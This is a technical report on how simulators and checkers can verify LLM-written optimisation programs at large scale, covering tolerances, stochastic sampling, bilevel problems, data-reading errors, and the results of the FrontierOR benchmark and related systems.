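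The simulator should store only the non-zero coefficients. For the median large instance, a full table of 18,000 constraints by 40,000 variables would have 720 million entries and take up nearly 6 GB. With ten non-zero coefficients per constraint, only 180,000 of those entries are non-zero.

Rules about pairs of things can be much slower to check than rules about single things. Suppose a machine has 100,000 jobs and can only do one at a time. The most obvious check compares every pair of jobs, which takes 100,000 × 99,999 / 2, or about 5 billion, comparisons. At 10 million comparisons per second, that takes more than eight minutes.

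A faster check sorts the jobs by starting time, then compares each job only with the next one. This is enough because a job that is still running when any later job starts is also still running when the next job starts. Sorting takes about 100,000 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 1.7 million comparisons, and the second step takes 99,999. The total is under 2 million comparisons, which take about a fifth of a second.

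The faster code is a little harder to get right. If the machine could do three jobs at once, for example, the program would have to sort all the starts and finishes together and keep a running count. When one job finishes at the moment another starts, the program must process the finish first, or it will count four jobs instead of three. Running the slow and fast checks on many small schedules and comparing their results can catch such mistakes.

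Even an eight-minute check may be acceptable in NEMO, which checks a problem's answer only a few times, but it would be far too slow in a program that improves a schedule through a million small changes. Such programs usually recheck only what has changed, which is fast but can give wrong results.

*FrontierOR* gives an example from graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. A program written by Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a running count of conflicts and stopped when it reached zero. The count started as a number of points, but the updates treated it as a number of connections, so it could reach zero too early. The program returned a colouring in which two connected points, 39 and 45, had the same colour. The benchmark's checker tested the finished colouring from scratch and found the conflict.

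### When each simulation is expensive

Some decisions are hard to judge without simulating a whole system, such as a city's traffic. In *SimTIO*, Li and Ke (2026) used language models to choose changes to traffic signals, speed limits and routes, and tested each change in SUMO, an established traffic simulator. They did not test whether a coding agent could write such a simulator, but their results show that a system may be able to test only a few decisions.

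SimTIO allows at most seven simulations of proposed changes per case: three for initial changes, up to two for refinements and up to two for combinations. The number of possible changes is far larger. The system looks for improvements to the ten worst bottlenecks and can choose among three speed reductions and four levels of rerouting, which gives up to 30 speed changes, 40 rerouting changes and 1,200 pairs of the two, not counting signal changes.

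Li and Ke tested the system on five US road networks, each with three sets of 2,400 simulated trips. The system found an acceptable improvement in 13 of the 15 cases. With the same limit on simulations, random search succeeded in 11 cases and a fixed set of rules in 12. The system reduced the time lost at the bottlenecks by 9.2% on average, but its advantage over the other two methods was not statistically significant.

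With so few simulations, a search like OSCAR's would have to stop early. A faster approximate check could first remove the clearly bad proposals, although it might also remove some good ones.

### Choosing a tolerance

On a large problem with fractional quantities, a simulator that doesn't tolerate rounding errors, like the one for the food problem, could reject almost every correct plan. Suppose rounding is equally likely to leave a region slightly above or below its need. If five regions should get exactly what they need, as in the food plan, a correct plan would pass only once in 32 attempts. With 1,000 such regions, it would practically never pass.

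Solvers also work within tolerances. By default, Gurobi accepts a constraint violation of up to 10⁻⁶ and lets an integer variable differ from an integer by up to 10⁻⁵. A stricter simulator would reject answers that the solver accepts.

*The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which each problem has its own checker. Constraints, including whole-number requirements, must typically hold to within 10⁻⁵, and the reported objective must usually be within 0.5% of the value the checker computes.

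Small violations can add up. If a million towns each receive 0.00001 tons less food than they need, every town passes a check with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, but the total shortage is 10 tons. With a tolerance of 0.001, the total could reach 1,000 tons. Minimising cost tends to produce such shortages because shipping less food is cheaper. A simulator could guard against this by reporting the total shortage as well as the largest shortage in any one town.

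The same tolerance can also mean different things in different units. An error of 10⁻⁵ is 10 grams if the program measures food in tons, but $10 if it measures a budget in millions of dollars.

Tolerances are especially risky for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose y is 1 if a warehouse opens and 0 if it stays closed, and the constraint x ≤ 1,000,000y limits the number of crates x it ships. If the solver returns y = 0.00001 and x = 10, the constraint holds exactly, and y is close enough to zero to count as a whole number. A checker that tests each formula separately would accept this solution, even though a closed warehouse ships 10 crates and almost none of its opening cost is counted.

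A simulator that first rounds y to 0 and then applies the real rule would reject this plan. OSCAR's decision syntax also helps, because it can require the warehouse's status to be written as "open" or "closed".

A fixed tolerance on the objective value becomes too strict as the numbers grow. If a program rounds a million costs to the nearest cent before adding them, the total typically changes by about $3. NEMO's validation prompt allows a difference of only 0.0001, so a correct answer would fail the check. A relative tolerance of one part in a million would allow a difference of $5 on a total of $5 million.

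The Challenge's 0.5% tolerance would allow a difference of $25,000 on the same total. This does little harm in the competition, because the score uses the checker's own value. But in NEMO the comparison is meant to reveal mistakes in the objective, and that tolerance would hide many small ones.

### When outcomes depend on chance

So far, each decision has had one definite cost. If demand or travel times are uncertain, the simulator has to estimate the average cost from many random scenarios, so the estimate has sampling error.

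Suppose two delivery plans differ in average cost by 0.1%, while the cost of each varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 20%. If the simulator tests each plan on n separate random days, the standard error of the difference is

20% × √(2/n).

For the gap of 0.1% to equal two standard errors, n must satisfy 0.1 = 2 × 20 × √(2/n), which gives n = 320,000 days for each plan. Even then, random variation would make the measured gap smaller than two standard errors about half of the time. For the measured gap to be at least two standard errors 80% of the time, the simulator would have to run about 630,000 days for each plan.

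Testing both plans on the same random days makes the comparison much easier. A day with heavy demand is expensive under either plan, so most of the variation cancels when the simulator subtracts one cost from the other. If the correlation between the two costs is ρ, the standard error becomes 20% × √(2(1 − ρ)/n). The table shows the effect for a gap of two standard errors, assuming that it takes one second to simulate a day:

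| Correlation between the costs | Days needed for each plan | Time to simulate both plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate days) | 320,000 | 7.4 days |
| 0.9 | 32,000 | 18 hours |
| 0.99 | 3,200 | 1.8 hours |
| 0.999 | 320 | 11 minutes |

Plans that differ only slightly will often have highly correlated costs, but plans that work very differently may not, so the saving is hard to predict. Li and Ke make this kind of comparison by testing every change to the road network on the same simulated trips as the original network.

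Sharing scenarios also matters for NEMO's acceptance rule. If the optimiser and the simulator each drew their own 100 random days, their estimates for the same plan would typically differ by almost 3%, and NEMO would reject correct answers. With the same 100 days, two correct programs should agree almost exactly.

One of the benchmark's problems is to decide when to switch 100 generators on and off over 24 hours, given 100 fixed scenarios for electricity demand. Both programs can compute the exact average cost over those scenarios, but the best plan for them may not be the best in general. If the standard deviation of the cost were 20% of the mean, the average over 100 random scenarios would have a standard error of 2%.

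Searching for better plans makes this problem worse because it tends to select plans that were lucky in the sample. Suppose 27 plans have the same true average cost and the simulator estimates each one with an independent error of 2%. On average, the plan that looks cheapest will appear about 4% cheaper than it is. Testing the selected plan again on new scenarios would give a fairer estimate.

Checking for rare violations also requires many scenarios. If a rule allows a van to be overloaded on no more than one day in 1,000, the simulator would have to run about 3,000 random days without an overload to show with 95% confidence that the plan satisfies the rule.

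### Problems where checking requires optimisation

A plan may have to work in the worst case instead of on average. Suppose a manufacturer has 50 suppliers and wants to know the most it could lose if ten failed. There are about 10 billion ways to choose ten suppliers. If each failure causes a fixed loss, the simulator can add the ten largest losses. But if the manufacturer can move orders from one supplier to another, each loss depends on which other suppliers have failed, so the simulator has to search for the worst combination.

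The checker for one *FrontierOR* problem also has to solve a linear optimisation problem to compute the objective, keeping the main decisions fixed and optimising the rest. DeepSeek-R1's program for this problem included an extra variable that could absorb the effects of uncertainty, but wrongly gave it a cost of zero. The program reported an objective of −9,274.33, where lower is better, but the checker computed −8,385.74. Multiplying the reported variables by their costs would not have revealed the mistake, because the extra variable would have added nothing to the total.

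Two-level (bilevel) problems, in which one party makes a decision and another responds in its own interest, have a related difficulty. Suppose a company sets the toll on a new road. Drivers can use a free road, which costs them $9 in fuel and time, or the new road, which costs them $5 plus the toll. With a toll of $3, they choose the new road and the company earns $3 from each driver.

A faulty formulation might let the company choose the drivers' route as well as the toll. The proposed solution could then be a $6 toll with everyone on the new road, for a reported revenue of $6 per driver. A simulator that only checked whether the route existed and multiplied the toll by the number of drivers would accept this plan. A correct simulator has to work out which road the drivers would choose. The new road would cost them $11, so they would take the free road and the company would earn nothing.

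With a toll of exactly $4, both roads cost the driver $9. The description then has to specify which road drivers choose, because the company's income depends on it.

In this example, the simulator only has to compare two roads. In a city, it would have to find the cheapest route for every driver, which is still manageable. But if the second party were a rival company deciding where to open warehouses, finding its best response could be as hard as the original problem. Many problems with whole-number variables also lack short proofs of optimality, so it is hard to confirm that a proposed response is the best one.

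NEMO's ban on optimising inside the simulator doesn't quite fit these cases. For a two-level problem, the instructions would need to let the simulator optimise the second party's response while leaving the first party's decision unchanged.

Wang and colleagues include robust, bilevel and stochastic problems among the competition's five types of formulation. Robust problems concern the worst case, and stochastic problems involve random outcomes.

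### More rules to encode

A problem with a million constraints may have only 20 different rules, such as "no van may exceed its capacity", applied to many vans and days. Adding vans makes the simulator slower but not necessarily harder to write, while each new kind of rule gives the coding agent another chance to make a mistake.

The more rules a problem has, the more likely the agent is to omit or misread at least one. If the chance of a mistake is 1% for each rule and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 10% with 10 rules, 39% with 50 and 63% with 100. Testing also takes more work, because checking whether any of 50 rules is missing requires at least 50 infeasible examples, complete or partial. OSCAR had about ten complete examples per problem.

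A program may also apply a rule correctly in most places but omit a special case. In the generator problem, all the generators start switched off, and each can increase its output only gradually. Qwen3.8-Max's program limited the increase from each hour to the next but left out the first hour. On a small test instance, a generator produced 166.88 units in that hour, although the limit was 140.

The large instance has 100 generators, 100 scenarios and 24 hours, so this rule requires 240,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 concern the first hour. A simulator with the same omission would make 96% of the comparisons correctly and could still accept a plan that the generators cannot carry out.

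### Reading the data correctly

The data for a large problem come in separate files that a program has to read, whereas a textbook problem includes its data in the description.

NEMO's extraction prompt requires the language model to write out every table in full. The food problem has a table of 36 transport costs, including the zeros for shipments within a region. A similar problem with 1,000 regions would have a million costs. Even if the model got only one number in a million wrong on average, there would be a 63% chance of at least one mistake in the table. The optimiser and the simulator would both use the wrong number, so their agreement would not reveal it.

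OSCAR avoids this copying because its simulator takes the data separately. But the program that reads the data can also contain mistakes. Suppose a file of 500 warehouses leaves the capacity blank when a warehouse has no limit, and the program reads a blank as zero. If this affects only one warehouse, the solver will probably find a feasible plan that doesn't use that warehouse. The plan may cost more than necessary, but a simulator that reads the file the same way will accept it.

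If the optimiser and the simulator read the data file with separate code, they may treat a blank entry differently. Before solving anything, the system could compare the number of records, the totals and the number of blanks that each program finds. It could also test the code on a very small file whose correct values a person has written down.

Bu and colleagues suggest extending their certification procedure to programs that read data, but they leave this to future work.

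The format of the answer causes similar trouble. In a *FrontierOR* problem about sending calls through a network, each connection has a number, and the operator can reject a call. DeepSeek-R1's program gave each rejected call an invented connection with a negative number, such as −3. The checker reported that these connections did not exist. A checker without this test could have matched −3 to a real connection, an error similar to misreading the region numbers in the food problem.

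### Errors in the benchmark's own checkers

*FrontierOR* put considerable work into its checkers and shows how difficult such programs are to get right. It first used Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to produce a description, a formulation, a reference solver program and a checker for each problem. It then ran every checker on the reference solutions.

This test found constraints that the checker implemented wrongly, tolerances that were too tight, and differences in how the checker and the solver program read the data. It also found mistakes in the solver programs, including missing constraints. But since it used only solutions meant to be feasible, it could not show that a checker was strict enough.

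Fifteen researchers with doctoral-level training in operations research and related fields then spent three weeks reviewing the material, with about 12 problems each. They found ambiguous descriptions, incomplete checkers, and checkers that tested nothing useful. Problems needed two or three rounds of repair on average.

When Bu and colleagues chose problems for OSCAR, they found that the material they examined still contained ambiguous descriptions, checkers that required an unstated input format, and disagreements between the descriptions, reference solutions and checkers.

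Wang and colleagues describe an audited release that covers all 180 problems and has 1,080 pairs of instances and reference solutions. Each reference solution passes its checker, but this again gives little information about false acceptances. Wang and colleagues do not list the corrections or connect the audit with the defects that Bu and colleagues found.

### Results on large problems

*FrontierOR* is the best evidence so far on how language models handle optimisation at a realistic scale. Its 180 problems come from papers published between 1992 and 2025, and each has one tiny instance and five large ones. Wang and colleagues report that the instances range from about 100 to 10 million variables and constraints.

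Twelve language models each had to write a program from the problem description and the data format. They could fix errors that stopped the program from running, but they could not see the checker. A program that solved the tiny instance well enough could then run for up to an hour on one processor core for each large instance.

The main score is the share of large instances on which the program returned a feasible answer with an objective value within 1% of Gurobi's or better, and took no longer than Gurobi. The table shows results for six of the models. The last column covers 50 problems the developers selected as especially hard.

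| Model | Program runs on tiny instance | Feasible on large instances | Feasible and within 1% | Within 1% and no slower | Feasible on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 69% | 60% | 39% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 58% | 44% | 30% | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 98% | 47% | 38% | 25% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 42% | 26% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93% | 34% | 29% | 22% | 16% |
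| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 81% | 9% | 8% | 4% | 5% |

The developers say that programs have more trouble producing feasible answers as instances grow, but they don't report feasibility by size. The table offers only indirect evidence. All twelve models had lower rates of feasible answers on the hard problems, by 4 to 18 percentage points, but the developers chose those problems for their size, their structure and how difficult they are for Gurobi to solve. The first two columns are also not directly comparable, because a program can run on the tiny instance and still give a wrong answer.

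When a program returned a feasible answer, its objective value was on average close to Gurobi's. Feasibility was therefore a major weakness. A good simulator can detect an infeasible answer, but it helps less when a program crashes or runs out of time, which the benchmark also counts as a failure.

A correct formulation may not be enough at this scale, because the models still have to write programs that can find a good answer in time. The developers gave five of the stronger models the mathematical formulation as well as the description for 50 problems. The average share of feasible answers was 46%, compared with 49% when the models had only the description.

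One problem is to choose a tour through some of 500 locations, collecting prizes along the way. Programs by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 both found feasible tours on all five large instances, so a simulator would accept all ten tours. But Fable's tours were within 0.01% of the reference value, while Opus's collected 7% to 20% less in prizes.

#### Improving programs with a checker's feedback

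Some evidence suggests that feedback from a reliable checker helps on large problems. For each of the 50 hard problems, the developers had three systems try to improve the same program. All three used GPT-5.6-Sol, and each could test 20 new versions on one large instance. The feedback included any violated constraints, the running time and the difference from Gurobi's objective value.

On the other four large instances, the original programs were feasible in 65% of cases. After the improvements, this rose to 89%, 93% or 96%, depending on the system. The share that were also within 1% of Gurobi's result and at least as fast rose from 51% to between 76% and 78%.

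These gains are large, but they relied on expert-reviewed checkers and a reference value for the objective, and a firm with a new problem would usually have neither. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the checker's messages from the effect of making more attempts.

Some revised programs worked on the test instance but failed on others. In one scheduling problem, the system added a backup method that respected the timing rules but not all the resource limits. The method improved the result on the test instance, but its schedule for another instance exceeded a limit. Running the simulator on every new answer, instead of only during development, would catch such failures.

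#### How good the reference answers are

Even Gurobi often cannot find a provably optimal answer in the time available. Wang and colleagues report that it fails to do so within an hour on 46% of the large instances, while *FrontierOR* itself gives 471 of 900, or 52%. The two figures may come from different versions of the benchmark.

For those 471 instances, the median gap between Gurobi's best answer and its bound is 24.3%. At that gap, if the best plan found so far costs $100, no plan can cost less than $75.70, but the true minimum could be anywhere between the two. Neither a simulator nor the reference answer can show how much the best plan could still be improved.

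#### What is known about NEMO and OSCAR

There are no published results for NEMO or OSCAR at this scale. Song and colleagues tested NEMO on nine sets of problems whose data fit in the written description. Bu and colleagues tested OSCAR on problems from *FrontierOR*, but used only the smallest instance of each, so its high accuracy on five problems does not show how it would perform on large instances.

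Larger instances might also change which formulation is best. Bu and colleagues found that some late revisions split a constraint into equivalent pieces, which could slow the solver on large instances without changing the answer. OSCAR's simulator does not measure solving time, so it would rank the original and split versions equally if both finished. Bu and colleagues suggest including solving time in future versions.

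The 39% score is still the best that Wang and colleagues report, in a description of the competition that includes rules from November 2026. However, the newest of the twelve models evaluated dates from August 2026. The evaluation does not include the newer GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which would probably do better. A Stanford University site that tracks AI benchmarks lists *FrontierOR* as not yet saturated, meaning that higher scores are still possible.

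The competition should provide newer evidence. In January 2027, teams will use AI agents to write programs for 60 of the 180 problems, and the programs will have between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to solve each instance. Teams will have access to the checkers at this stage. The final in February will use new problems with secret checkers, so teams that want to check their answers will have to write their own checkers.
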